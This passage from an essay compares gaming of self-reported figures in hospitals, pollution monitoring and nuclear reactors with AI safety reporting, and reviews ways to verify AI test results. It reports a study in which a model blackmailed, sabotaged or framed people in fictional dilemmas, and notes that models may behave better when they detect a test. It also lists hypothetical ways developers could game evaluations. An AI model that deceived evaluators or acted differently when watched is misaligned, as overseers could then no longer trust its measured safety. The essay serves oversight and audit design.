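Waiting times in England also improved by more than gaming can easily explain. In March 2003 England reported almost nobody waiting over 12 months for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares were 10, 16 and 22 percent. *A new economics of public services*, which draws on experience in the UK and New Zealand, concludes that well-designed targets were effective, and that rewards and penalties work best when they affect reputation rather than money.

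*Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, by Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), provides the best evidence that a target can save lives despite gaming. They studied 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, when hospitals had to deal with 95 percent of patients within four hours. A chart of the waiting times has a very large spike just before the four-hour mark.

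The researchers had no reliable data from before the target, so they estimated how long patients would have waited without it. They fitted a smooth curve to the waits under three hours and over 400 minutes, where the target should have had little effect, and used it to fill in the waits between. Comparing this curve with the real waits, they estimated that the target saved affected patients 21 minutes on average. They then compared the death rate before the four-hour mark with the rate they would expect if hospitals had only moved some slower patients into that group. Deaths within 30 days were 14 percent lower among affected patients.

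The target's benefit shrank with time. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* reports that the risk of death within a year fell from 9 to 8.7 percent, which still amounts to about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

Hospitals did game the target during these years by admitting more patients to wards to end their recorded waits. These extra patients received little treatment, but admitting them raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5 percent. Gruber and colleagues credit the lives saved to shorter waits, because the fall in deaths varied with how much waits shortened and not with how likely the hospital was to admit patients.

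Researchers also checked whether hospitals had changed the recorded times. Accurately recorded waits in minutes should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, and less than 1 percent of the records looked wrong by this test. The test would miss false times spread evenly across the digits. But many hospitals narrowly missed the target and paid fines that they could have avoided by altering a few more records.

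The estimate of lives saved depends on the assumption that the patients whom hospitals hurried were otherwise like those they didn't hurry. The researchers compared the two groups by age and other characteristics and found little difference. Other evidence is mixed. A study of more than 5 million English patients linked delays of six to eight hours to one extra death for every 82 patients (Scimex, *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*), while an Australian study of a similar four-hour rule found less overcrowding but no clear effect on deaths (Open Forum).

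I would be wrong, then, to treat a spike at a threshold as proof of cheating.

The same shape in the figures came from altered records at the ambulance trusts, but mostly from faster treatment in the emergency departments. A checker who finds this shape therefore needs the underlying records to tell what caused it.

### The same types in AI safety figures

AI researchers have observed one of these patterns in an experiment. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well lowered the rate to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the training answers also explained the ethical reasoning, and to about 1 percent with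 nearly three times as much of that training.

Judged by that test alone, the model seemed about twenty times better behaved. But training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit that used other situations. Training the model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas was much less like the test, yet it matched the best test results with about 1/28 of the data and also improved the audit results.

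This is a mild form of output distortion, since the unmeasured behaviour failed to improve rather than getting worse. Anthropic's researchers published the problem themselves and warned that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect, so it is not a sign of bad faith. The problem affected real products. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios of this kind. The model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

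The table applies each type of gaming to an AI safety figure. Examples marked "conjecture" are extrapolated from hospitals and schools, and are not evidence that any developer has done this.

| Type | AI example | Sign to look for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratchet effect | A developer could cut dangerous answers to 1 percent but stops at 4, expecting the regulator to turn this year's result into next year's limit | The rate falls in small steps to just under each new limit, although better safeguards were ready | Conjecture |
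| Threshold effect | A developer strengthens its safeguards until the rate is just under a 5 percent limit, then stops | Results for many models bunch just under the limit | Conjecture |
| Output distortion | A developer trains a model on scenarios like those in the test | The test result improves, but results on different tests of the same behaviour don't | Observed |
| Creative categorization | A developer leaves out dangerous answers if the information is already online | The share of answers left out grows as the reported rate falls | Conjecture |
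| Altered records | Staff re-mark borderline dangerous answers as refusals | Fresh graders disagree with the marks, mostly in one direction | Conjecture |
| Extra effort while someone is measuring | A developer runs stricter filters during the regulator's test | Dangerous answers become more common after the test ends | Conjecture |

Ratchet effects occur only when a regulator tightens its limits in response to results, but AI developers mostly set their own limits and can choose easy ones. In August 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published two numerical conditions for releasing a model (xAI, 2025). The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure to lie.

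A limit of one half looks lenient. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* adds that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment, so even a strict limit would have offered little reassurance about it. In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) describes how it decides whether a risk is acceptable but gives neither number. It may have had good reasons for the change, but outsiders can no longer compare a new model's results with those limits.

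Under the 1-in-20 limit, a single mark could matter as much as a reactor's fourth shutdown. In a test of 500 questions, 24 dangerous answers would be a pass and 25 a fail. There are too few developers for a chart of their published rates to reveal much bunching, but one test can produce thousands of marked answers, and a regulator that obtains them can look for the kind of spike that exposed gaming by the ambulance trusts.

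An auditor can also have new graders re-mark answers from both sides of the threshold without seeing the original marks. If honest mistakes are equally likely in either direction, the chance that ten of them would all benefit the developer is about 1 in 1,000.

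## How accurate self-reported environmental data have proved

Graders who re-mark a developer's answers still rely on the developer's own records. Pollution researchers can often take independent measurements, because smoke leaves the factory site and anyone with the right instrument can measure it. Their work is the largest body of evidence on how well self-reported figures match outside measurements.

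A report that is too low isn't necessarily a lie. Many plants calculate their emissions instead of measuring them, roughly like this:

reported emissions = activity × emission factor × (1 − share removed by filters)

A plant's emissions can be calculated by multiplying its activity, such as the tonnes of coal it burned, by an emission factor, which is a standard amount of pollution per tonne, usually taken from tests at other plants. The total comes out too low if someone falsifies an input, the factor is out of date, or the calculation leaves out a source of pollution such as a leaking tank. The gaps researchers have found range from almost nothing to a factor of 64, and lying probably contributed least to the largest ones.

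### Tests of the digits

The cheapest check needs no instruments at all. The Toxics Release Inventory is a public US database to which factories report each year how much they release of certain chemicals. In many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, low first digits are more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that begin with the digit *d*:

P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

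Under Benford's law, 30.1 percent of the numbers in a data set start with 1, 17.6 percent with 2 and only 4.6 percent with 9. People who make up numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly.

Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared factories' reported emissions with readings from US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pollution monitors. Where the monitors' readings began most often with 1 and less often with each higher digit, the researchers expected the factories' figures to follow the same pattern. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not, and the researchers concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. They also found that the monitors did not always show a similar drop when factories reported large drops in emissions.

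Odd digits can come from rounding, guessing or copying last year's number, without any intent to deceive. The test would also miss a simple fraud in which every factory reported exactly half its true emissions. Benford's law holds whatever units people use, so the first digits would still look normal. Regulators can therefore take only limited reassurance from a later analysis of the inventory's release and disposal data, which found that the digits did fit the law and found no sign of widespread error or manipulation.

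Accuracy can also change when reporting rules change. From the 2001 reporting year, the EPA lowered the amount of lead at which a factory has to report. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used Benford's law to study this change and described the improvement in accuracy as a puzzle. Lead totals from 2001 onward also include more factories and aren't comparable with earlier ones, so the EPA (2018) leaves lead out of its comparison of 2000 with 2005.

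### Satellites over Chinese power plants

In July 2014 China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide in the chimney gases of existing coal plants. The limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most regions, and to 50 in "key regions", which are crowded and heavily polluted. The plants run their own chimney monitors, which record the concentration every hour, and the readings go onto a public website. Satellites provide a separate measurement of sulphur dioxide that a plant's managers can't alter.

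Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, collected these readings for 256 plants in four provinces. Their comparison with NASA satellite data covers only 35 plants, each accounting for at least half of the power-plant capacity within 35 kilometres, because most plants stand too close to others for a satellite to tell them apart. The table shows the changes after the deadline, adjusted for the season and for differences between plants, with the paper's logarithmic units converted into percentages.

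| Region | New limit (mg per cubic metre) | Fall in sulphur dioxide according to the plants' monitors | Fall according to the satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 | 28% | 19% |
| Key regions | 50 | 40% | None |

In the regions with the looser limit, the satellite data support the plants' reports. The satellite also detects sulphur dioxide from other sources, which makes the fall in the plants' emissions look smaller. When the researchers kept only plants with at least 70 percent of the capacity in the surrounding area, the reported and satellite measurements fell by almost the same amount.

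Plants in the key regions reported a bigger fall in pollution, but the satellite detected no fall there. Karplus and colleagues say this suggests misreporting. They found another clue in gaps in the monitoring data, which lasted 19 days on average. Plants in key regions reported much better compliance after a gap than before it, while plants elsewhere reported little change. But the plants may instead have shifted production to dirtier units that had no monitors, in which case every published reading could be correct.

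The sample is also small. The result for key regions rests on 190 of the 901 monthly observations, equivalent to about seven plants. Given the margin of error, the true fall in the reported figures could be anywhere from 4 to 62 percent. The result is a good reason to inspect those plants, but it is far from proof.

Many plants in key regions reported exceeding the new limit. After the deadline, their own monitors showed them complying only about half the time, compared with nearly always under the old limit. They published these readings even though penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit, which gave plants that couldn't comply a reason to lie. The researchers conclude that manipulation was far from universal but may have increased as compliance became harder.

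### When China automated its city monitors

Chinese city governments reported their own outdoor air quality, and their officials were more likely to be promoted if they met their targets. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) examined daily readings from 2001 to 2010 and found a suspicious jump at the cut-off for a "blue-sky day" in about half of the cities. The suspicious readings tended to come on days when they were hardest to detect. Like the jump in ambulance times at eight minutes, this pattern appears only near the cut-off, so it can't show whether officials also understated pollution on much dirtier days.

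A change in how readings reached the central government made it possible to check how accurate the self-reported data had been. Local bureaus used to collect the data and send it on without validation, so officials could leave out the worst hours or write down lower numbers. Cities then switched, on different dates, to an automated system that sends readings to the central government in real time and raises an alert when neighbouring stations disagree.

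In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, from just before and just after the switch to automated monitoring at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 rose at once by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 percent of the average after automation, and stayed higher. This means cities had been reporting about 65 percent of the true level. Satellite data show no jump in pollution at that moment, and the cities kept the same instruments and methods for measuring PM10.

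Leaving out some of the missing pollution may have been legal. Greenstone and colleagues note that a daily average used to require only 12 hours of readings and now requires 20. Under the old rule, an official could have dropped half of the day's readings and still met the minimum.

The researchers also estimated the jump separately for 74 cities. In 33 of them it was too large to attribute to chance, and in 12 of those it exceeded 75 micrograms. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) reports that the estimate was positive in more than 70 percent of the cities, so the problem was widespread. It was worse in poorer and more polluted cities. Some of the cities without a statistically clear jump probably reported honestly, but others may have understated their pollution by a small amount, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in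 the weather.

### Aircraft and satellites over oil and gas fields

The largest gap comes from the oil sands of Alberta, Canada, where companies extract a thick form of petroleum called bitumen. In 2018 researchers made 30 flights around and downwind of the sites. He, Ditto and colleagues report in *Total organic carbon measurements reveal major gaps in petrochemical emissions reporting* that the aircraft carried two carbon dioxide analysers, one with a catalyst that turned organic gases into carbon dioxide. This let the team measure all the organic carbon in the air, apart from methane, without knowing which compounds to look for.

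At the three highest-emitting mines, the researchers estimated that emissions for the year were 20 to 64 times what the companies had reported. The 12 sites in the study together released about as much organic carbon as Canada's official inventory gave for all human sources nationwide.

The flights covered only a few hours, so the researchers used the companies' own annual figures for nitrogen oxides to scale their measurements up to a full year. A cruder method, multiplying the hourly rate by the hours in a year, gave results that differed by at most a factor of three. That uncertainty is large, but far too small to explain the gap between measured and reported emissions.

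The researchers attribute most of the gap to heavier compounds, which companies and regulators don't usually measure. These made up about 61 percent of the carbon in the densest plumes, though the share varied widely. They probably don't explain the whole gap, because the lighter compounds that companies do usually measure made up about 17 percent of the carbon in those plumes. If that share held all year, the lighter compounds alone would total at least three times the reported figure. The companies' calculations probably also left out sources or used factors that were too low.

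Canada's rules already required oil-sands companies to report the heavier compounds, so what the companies reported did not match what the rules required. Mongabay (2024) describes their estimation methods as perhaps legal but "woefully inaccurate". None of this shows that anyone at the companies knew the figures were wrong, but a company that keeps using the same methods after the study will find it harder to claim it did not know.

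Methane surveys have found large gaps too, but most test government estimates rather than company reports. Evan Sherwin and colleagues combined nearly a million aerial measurements of oil and gas sites in six US regions, which produce about half of the country's onshore oil. They found total methane emissions roughly three times the official estimate. The share of gas that escaped ranged from 0.75 percent of production in one region to 9.63 percent in another, so a standard rate that suited the first region would understate the second by a factor of about 13. Petron, a scientist outside the team quoted by the Associated Press (2024), said that most official accounts ignore "super-emitters", the few sites that leak enormous amounts.

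Newer satellite data show a similar pattern. Between May 2024 and June 2025, MethaneSAT, a satellite owned by the American campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, measured 45 regions that together produce half of the world's onshore oil and gas. Emissions averaged 50 percent above official estimates, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Data from satellite tracking methane releases shows that emissions surpass what’s officially recorded* (2026). The article describes this as underreporting by oil and gas operations, but a comparison with official inventories isn't enough to show that. In the Permian Basin, the largest US oil field, emissions were nearly four times the EPA's estimate, and Gizmodo reported that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse was opening an investigation into the difference. An investigator with access to company records might be able to establish how much of it comes from false reports.

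Outside checks can also stop. The Environmental Defense Fund lost contact with the $88 million MethaneSAT satellite after about a year of measurements, according to Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution*.

Comparisons with individual companies' reports are rarer. *Emissions dissonance* (Lepere, Maso and colleagues, 2025) compared satellite observations of companies' facilities with the greenhouse gas emissions the companies reported in filings and public disclosures. Among companies that under-reported, observed emissions were more than three times the reported ones. Because this figure leaves out all other companies, it can't be used to judge how accurately a typical company reports.

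### Days when nobody is measuring

A figure can mislead even if every reading behind it is accurate. The EPA uses monitors to decide whether each US county meets the national standard for particle pollution. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal road funding. To save money, many sites take a reading only every sixth day, and the EPA publishes the dates a year ahead.

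Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around monitoring sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. A regulator could reasonably ignore a gap that small if it were uniform, but it rose to over 7 percent when a county's recent readings had come close to the standard and was almost zero when the county's air had recently been good.

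It's hard to think of an innocent reason for the gap, because neither the weather nor business follows a six-day cycle. Sites that took readings every day had no such gap, and elsewhere it disappeared when a six-day monitor went out of service. Local governments seem to have played a part. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, they were 10 percent more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less on days when the monitors were running. Volkswagen's cars similarly ran cleaner during official tests, but this case involved whole counties.

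Daily readings would have prevented this at a modest price. According to EPA figures from 1993, a site cost about $41,000 a year with daily readings and $21,000 with a reading every six days. Zou estimates that the intermittent schedule saved about $12 million a year nationwide.

The operator of a pollution monitor can also switch it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether more than 1,300 US monitors tended to stop sampling on days when local governments had issued pollution alerts based on their own forecasts. One monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33 percent fewer samples on those days. The researchers found clusters of monitors with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas, so the practice occurs but doesn't appear to be the norm.

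### Self-audits and inspections in Norway

In all of these comparisons, the two measurements may not have covered the same thing. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, reports an experiment that largely avoids this problem, because Norway's environmental agency chose at random which firms would check themselves and which it would visit. The firms imported toys, electronics and other goods from Asia, and the rules concerned hazardous substances in those goods. The experiment therefore tested self-reporting about compliance rather than about emissions.

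The agency carried out 534 audits between 2008 and 2010. In 420 of them the firm filled in a form and posted it back. In the other 114 an official visited the firm and filled in the same form. Agency staff then judged from each form whether the firm had broken a rule.

They found at least one violation at 54 percent of the firms that officials visited, but at only 30 percent of those that checked themselves. Self-audits thus caught 44 percent fewer violators. (The paper gives this as 80 percent fewer, but 80 percent is how many *more* the visits caught.)

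Telle reads the difference as evidence of evasion, but accepts that some firms may not have known the rules, or that the two kinds of audit may have found different kinds of violation. Ignorance is plausible because the agency had hardly enforced these rules before 2007, and a toy importer may have little idea which plastics contain a banned substance.

More encouragingly, if the visits found every violator, more than half of the violating firms revealed their violations on their own forms. The agency normally starts with a warning letter instead of a fine, so firms risk fairly little by reporting honestly.

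A letter announcing more frequent audits had no effect on compliance, but being audited improved it. Staff found violations at 26 percent of firms that had been audited the year before, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

### What made the figures better or worse, and whether it applies to AI

Figures were least reliable where those reporting them had a lot to lose from honesty, as with Chinese plants subject to the 50-milligram limit and American counties close to the federal standard. AI developers face no such legal limit yet, so they have less to lose from honest reporting than they would under one. A regulator that plans to introduce a limit should collect figures and run some of its own tests before announcing it. Karplus and colleagues could estimate the effect of China's new limits only because the plants had started publishing hourly readings some months earlier.

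The chance of an outside measurement can change how companies behave as well as what they report. *The Value of Environmental Monitoring* (Ambrose and Chia, 2024) found 46.7 percent lower toxic emissions in areas of the US that gained a monitoring station, along with a 2.6 percent drop in the number of industrial facilities. Measuring a public AI model from outside is much cheaper than flying an aircraft around a mine, since anyone can open an account and send it requests. But a developer that recognised the regulator's account could apply stricter filters to it, so the regulator should use ordinary accounts and not announce the dates of its tests.

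Who controlled the readings seems to have mattered more than who owned the instrument. Chinese power plants outside the key regions ran their own monitors, and satellite data broadly matched their readings. The cities kept the same PM10 instruments, but their figures became more accurate when the readings began to go straight to the central government. AI developers will probably keep running most safety tests on their own computers. They could still send the regulator each result as it comes in, which would make it much harder to run 27 variants and mention only the best. The regulator would also have to ask about gaps in the results, given what happened after the gaps in key regions.

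Other parts of the comparison don't hold. A model's rate of dangerous answers depends on the test setup, while a chimney emits the same amount of sulphur dioxide whoever measures it. The shares from Norway and China also don't show how often AI developers misreport, because the people reporting were toy importers and city officials, whose incentives were quite different.

The oil sands may be the closest parallel, because a developer tests for the kinds of misuse it has thought of, much as the mining companies reported the compounds they were used to measuring. If the developer tests typed questions but not long tasks in which the model uses other software, its safety figure leaves out a possible source of harm, and an auditor who checks only the recorded answers will not find the omission.

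The aircraft measurements avoided this problem by covering all the carbon at once. A rough equivalent for AI would be to take a random sample of real conversations and count serious harm of any kind, whether or not a test covers it. Privacy and the rarity of serious harm would make this difficult. If a harm occurs in one conversation in a million, a checker would need to sample about three million to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

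## Independent records behind reactor data and behind AI data

Researchers could check the pollution reported by Chinese power plants by satellite because the pollution was in the air whether or not anyone reported it. An unplanned reactor shutdown is even easier to check because it leaves evidence with several organisations. A test of an AI model usually leaves evidence only with the company that ran it.

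### The trail left by one reactor shutdown

At 7:28 a.m. on 10 July 2024, Unit 2 of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was running at 24 percent of full power when someone tripped the turbine by hand. The reactor then shut down automatically. Water in the reactor vessel fell to a level that triggers signals to seal off parts of the containment. The plant's operator described these events to the NRC in a notification that the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA) reposted as *Peach Bottom* (2024).

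The first outside record comes from electricity grid operators, who meter the power each plant supplies because it has to be paid for, and replaced when it stops. The plant's managers can't edit those readings. However, lost output shows only that the plant stopped supplying power, and a planned shutdown looks much the same. A reactor that trips at 24 percent power also leaves a smaller dip than one that trips at full power.

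The law creates a second record. The operator had to notify the NRC within four hours, and did so by phone and email. A written licensee event report is due within 60 days of discovery for existing reactors and, according to eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, for plants licensed under a newer set of rules. According to an NRC training text, these reports help with emergency response and let plants learn from one another's experience. Outsiders use them too. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams* counts every confirmed scram (a rapid shutdown) in the US and tracks how long reactors take to return to 95 percent power.

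Inspectors check the shutdown indicator against the event reports, according to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Verification* (2024). Licensees submit the indicators voluntarily, but the event reports are compulsory, so a licensee would gain little by omitting a shutdown only from the indicator.

The control-room logs belong to the licensee, which could in principle alter them, but any altered version would still have to match the grid's meters and the phone call. Logs are most useful for details that nobody outside the plant can see, such as whether a shutdown had complications, which would count towards a separate indicator. Peach Bottom's notification described its shutdown as "not complex", and an inspector would check that against the logs.

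Chemistry samples can show damaged fuel, which leaks radioactive iodine into the cooling water, but they can't show that a reactor tripped. They are weaker evidence than a meter reading because the licensee's own staff take and analyse them, although an inspector can watch the sampling.

The NRC also stations at least two inspectors at every operating plant. To hide the Peach Bottom shutdown, the operator would have had to deceive those inspectors, explain the missing electricity to the grid operator and keep its own workforce quiet, and doing so would have lowered the count by only one. The NRC has proposed dropping prompt notifications for some non-emergency events, which could slightly reduce the available records, but the meters and the inspectors would remain.

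### Reactor indicators with weaker records

Other reactor figures are much easier to dispute. In emergency drills, staff have to classify the emergency, notify the authorities and recommend how to protect the public. One indicator is the share of these tasks they do correctly and on time. The licensee stages most of the drills and grades its own staff. Inspectors can read the paperwork and attendance sheets afterwards, but no outside meter recorded whether the first notification took 14 minutes, which counts as a success, or 16, which doesn't.

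The drill indicator still has some value. When the NRC tested it on 1994 to 1997 data from 70 plants, the indicator generally picked out the plants whose emergency preparedness was already getting worse.

The indicators for backup equipment have a different weakness. They depend partly on how often a pump or generator fails when the plant tries to use it, and a licensee may estimate the number of attempts. Two failures in 100 attempts is a 2 percent failure rate, but two in an estimated 160 is 1.25 percent. A failure leaves a repair record, while an uneventful start leaves much less evidence, so the number of attempts deserves at least as much suspicion as the number of failures.

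### What an AI test leaves behind

An AI safety test is more like a drill than a shutdown. Suppose the developer in the earlier example sent its model 500 dangerous requests and marked ten of the answers as usable, which gives its figure of 2 percent. The test leaves behind the requests, settings, answers and marks. If the answers average 1,000 words, they take up about 3 megabytes on the developer's machines, and anyone with the right password can delete them.

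The developer can also rerun the test until it gets a result it likes, but Peach Bottom's operator can't repeat what happened on the morning of 10 July. A checker can't look for the consequences of the ten dangerous answers, because nobody acted on them, and the kind of harm the test represents may never have occurred anywhere.

| Reactor record | Who holds it | Nearest AI equivalent | Who holds it |
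|---|---|---|---|
| Lost output | Grid operator | Computing time used | Developer, or the cloud company it rents from |
| Control-room log | Licensee | Test log | Developer |
| Event report | NRC, which publishes it | Incident report to California | The state, in confidence |
| Coolant sample | Licensee | Stored answers, which others can re-mark | Developer |
| Drill record | Licensee | The safety test itself | Developer |
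| Inspectors on site | NRC | No law yet requires any | Nobody |

Several technical methods could partly make up for what is missing, but few are routinely used for safety figures. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found that three had offered customers tools for testing models but none of those three cryptographically signed the results.

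### Fingerprints of the tested model

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, the file's fingerprint. Changing one of a model's billions of numbers produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. A developer can therefore publish the fingerprint of the model it tested without revealing the model. An auditor can later compute the fingerprint of the model in service and compare the two with very little computation.

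A fingerprint can support the claim that the tested model is the one customers get. If Meta had published one beside its Arena rating, anyone who downloaded Llama 4 Maverick could have seen within minutes that the rated model was a different one. Most leading developers don't let people download their models, so an auditor would need access to the developer's machines to make the comparison.

The fingerprint also has to cover more than the model file, because filters and standing instructions to the model are usually stored separately, and changing them can change its behaviour a great deal. Many companies serve compressed copies of their models, and even harmless compression alters the fingerprint as completely as swapping in another model would. A match shows only which model the developer tested, and the test itself may still have been poor.

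### Signed and retained test logs

With a digital signature, anyone can check who issued a file and whether it has changed since. A developer can go further and chain its log entries together, so that each fingerprint depends on everything before it:

*h*(*n*) = *H*(*h*(*n* − 1), entry *n*)

Here *H* is the hash function and *h*(*n*) is the fingerprint of the log after entry *n*. If someone edits or deletes the twelfth entry, every fingerprint from the twelfth onwards changes. A developer that sent the latest fingerprint to its regulator each evening could no longer rewrite the previous day's results unnoticed, and the regulator would learn nothing about the tests until it asked for the log. Storage and computing would cost very little.

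The log supports the claim that a result has not changed since a certain date. It would also expose a company that logged 27 runs and later removed 26 of them. But staff can do practice runs on a machine that isn't connected to the log, and a company can sign a false entry. The log is therefore much more useful if the law also requires developers to record every run, because an unlogged run, if discovered, is then a violation in itself.

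According to Ansari, Anthropic and Google already sign their models' intermediate reasoning so that their own services can detect tampering. Ansari thinks other companies could do the same within 6 to 12 months if a regulator required it. Letting outsiders verify the signatures would take more work.

### Computing records

The closest AI equivalent of the grid's meter is a record of computing time. Many developers rent processors from cloud companies, which track usage for billing. Those records cost nothing extra to create, and the developer can't alter them. They could help support a developer's claim about a large job, such as a claim that it did no major retraining between the test and the launch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that secure chips might eventually certify that total training stayed below a legal limit.

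Safety tests are too small to show up in the same way. Suppose the 500 answers come to a million tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports a speed of 202 tokens a second for a small model on one graphics processor. At that speed, the test would take 83 minutes. A frontier model needs more chips, but a developer with thousands of them could repeat the test all day without visibly changing its bill. Ansari found no vendor that offers energy monitoring for individual requests, and rates the idea as speculative.

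### Testing whether a service runs the stated model

Outsiders can learn something about which model a service runs without any help from the company. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a method that sends the same prompts to a public service and to a trusted copy of the model. Models answer with some randomness, so two answers from the same model usually differ. The method checks whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source do:

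distance = *S*(service, service) + *S*(copy, copy) − 2 × *S*(service, copy)

*S* is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt, measured by the number of positions at which they have the same token. The tester then shuffles the answers between the two piles many times and recalculates the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95 percent of the distances after shuffling, the tester concludes that the service is not running the same model in the same way.

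With about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, the method detected changes such as compression with a median success rate of 77.4 percent. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each. It flagged 11 as different from the models Meta had released. It would flag one or two of 31 by chance, so most of the differences were real. They weren't necessarily fraud, since a provider might have compressed the model to save money or set it up wrongly.

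*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to unofficial resellers of commercial models and found that a model one of them sold as GPT-5 gave measurably different answers from the official service. The paper warns that passing the test does not prove honesty, since the test covers only the sampled answers.

False accusations may be the more serious problem for a regulator. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing methods on a coding service that was running the model it named. Each method wrongly reported a substitution under at least one legitimate setting, and the 2024 test did so every time the service had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. One of the six, *AgentProv* (2026), identifies a model by the software tools it selects and had detected all 630 substitutions in its own experiments.

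Collecting more answers can make false accusations more likely, because a change of settings produces a real difference in the answers, which a larger sample detects more reliably. Lu and colleagues instead list every setting the provider may use and reject the provider's claim only if none of them explains the answers. On one model, this reduced the share of honest services falsely accused from 68.6 percent to 1.4 percent.

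A dishonest provider can also cheat only some of the time, for example by sending 10 percent of its requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that other tests had no power to detect this with 200 requests when they allowed for the same range of legitimate settings as its own method.

For models that nobody can download, the trusted copy is normally the developer's own public service, so outsiders can detect when a reseller substitutes a different model but not when the developer does. A regulator could get round this by recording the model's answers to a set of ordinary questions during the official safety test, then asking the same questions through ordinary accounts after launch. Matching answers would support the claim that customers are still getting the tested model, and the check would cost little enough to repeat every week.

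### Proofs and secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to show that a model with private weights (the numbers it learned in training) had achieved a stated score on a public test. With this method, nobody would have to trust the developer's machines, but Ansari finds that for the largest models it still requires orders of magnitude too much computing for commercial use, and puts it in a category roughly five to ten years away.

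Secure hardware is closer to practical use. Some processors can seal off part of a computer and encrypt its memory so that even the machine's owner can't see or change what happens inside. The chip also holds a secret key from its manufacturer and uses it to sign a statement of what software is running. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the developer loads its model into the sealed area and an auditor loads the test. The hardware then signs a statement linking the score to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions, and the statement goes into a public log.

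Their prototype ran a small, compressed Llama model on ordinary processors at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. That is about 48 times the $0.12 it cost to run an uncompressed version on a graphics processor without the security.

The extra computing required has since fallen a long way. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a graphics processor with built-in security, and put the extra computing below 5 percent. The auditors used questions that no model had processed before and that Google never saw. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing did.

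Google played a large role in the pilot's check of its own model. The test ran in Google's cloud, Google's services signed and verified the hardware's statement, and the auditors could not inspect all of Google's code. They knew this and accepted it. The model was also small enough to run on a single processor, while the largest models need many. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the gap between demonstrations of this technology and production systems "substantial".

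A signed statement from the hardware that ran the test is the strongest available support for the claim that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, provided the hardware is sound and someone independent verifies the statement. The developer can still practice the test elsewhere until it expects a good result. And if the model behaves better when it detects a test, the signed score will still make it look better than it is.

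### Incidents that users see

A person who receives weapon instructions from a model, or a business whose files a model deletes, has evidence that didn't come from the developer. One well-documented case can refute a claim that the model never does something, but not a claim that it does so 2 percent of the time, because nobody outside the company knows how many similar requests the model refused.

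A lack of incidents also does little to support the figure, because people who get help with a weapon have good reason to keep quiet about it. An incident record costs the regulator almost nothing to collect, but someone may already have been hurt by the time it exists.

Users' evidence is also easy to fake, since anyone can edit a screenshot. The design by Schnabl and colleagues would help, because its sealed hardware can attach a signed statement to each answer showing which model produced it and how that model scored in its audit. A user could then show a regulator a dangerous answer, and the developer couldn't plausibly deny that its model produced it.

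### Whether software logs can be better than reactor records

An engineer at an AI company might object that this comparison is too favorable to reactor data. A control-room log is a summary, but a test log can hold the full text of every request and answer, along with the exact settings. Other people can re-mark all 500 answers. They can also run the whole test again, whereas a reactor inspector can't repeat a shutdown.

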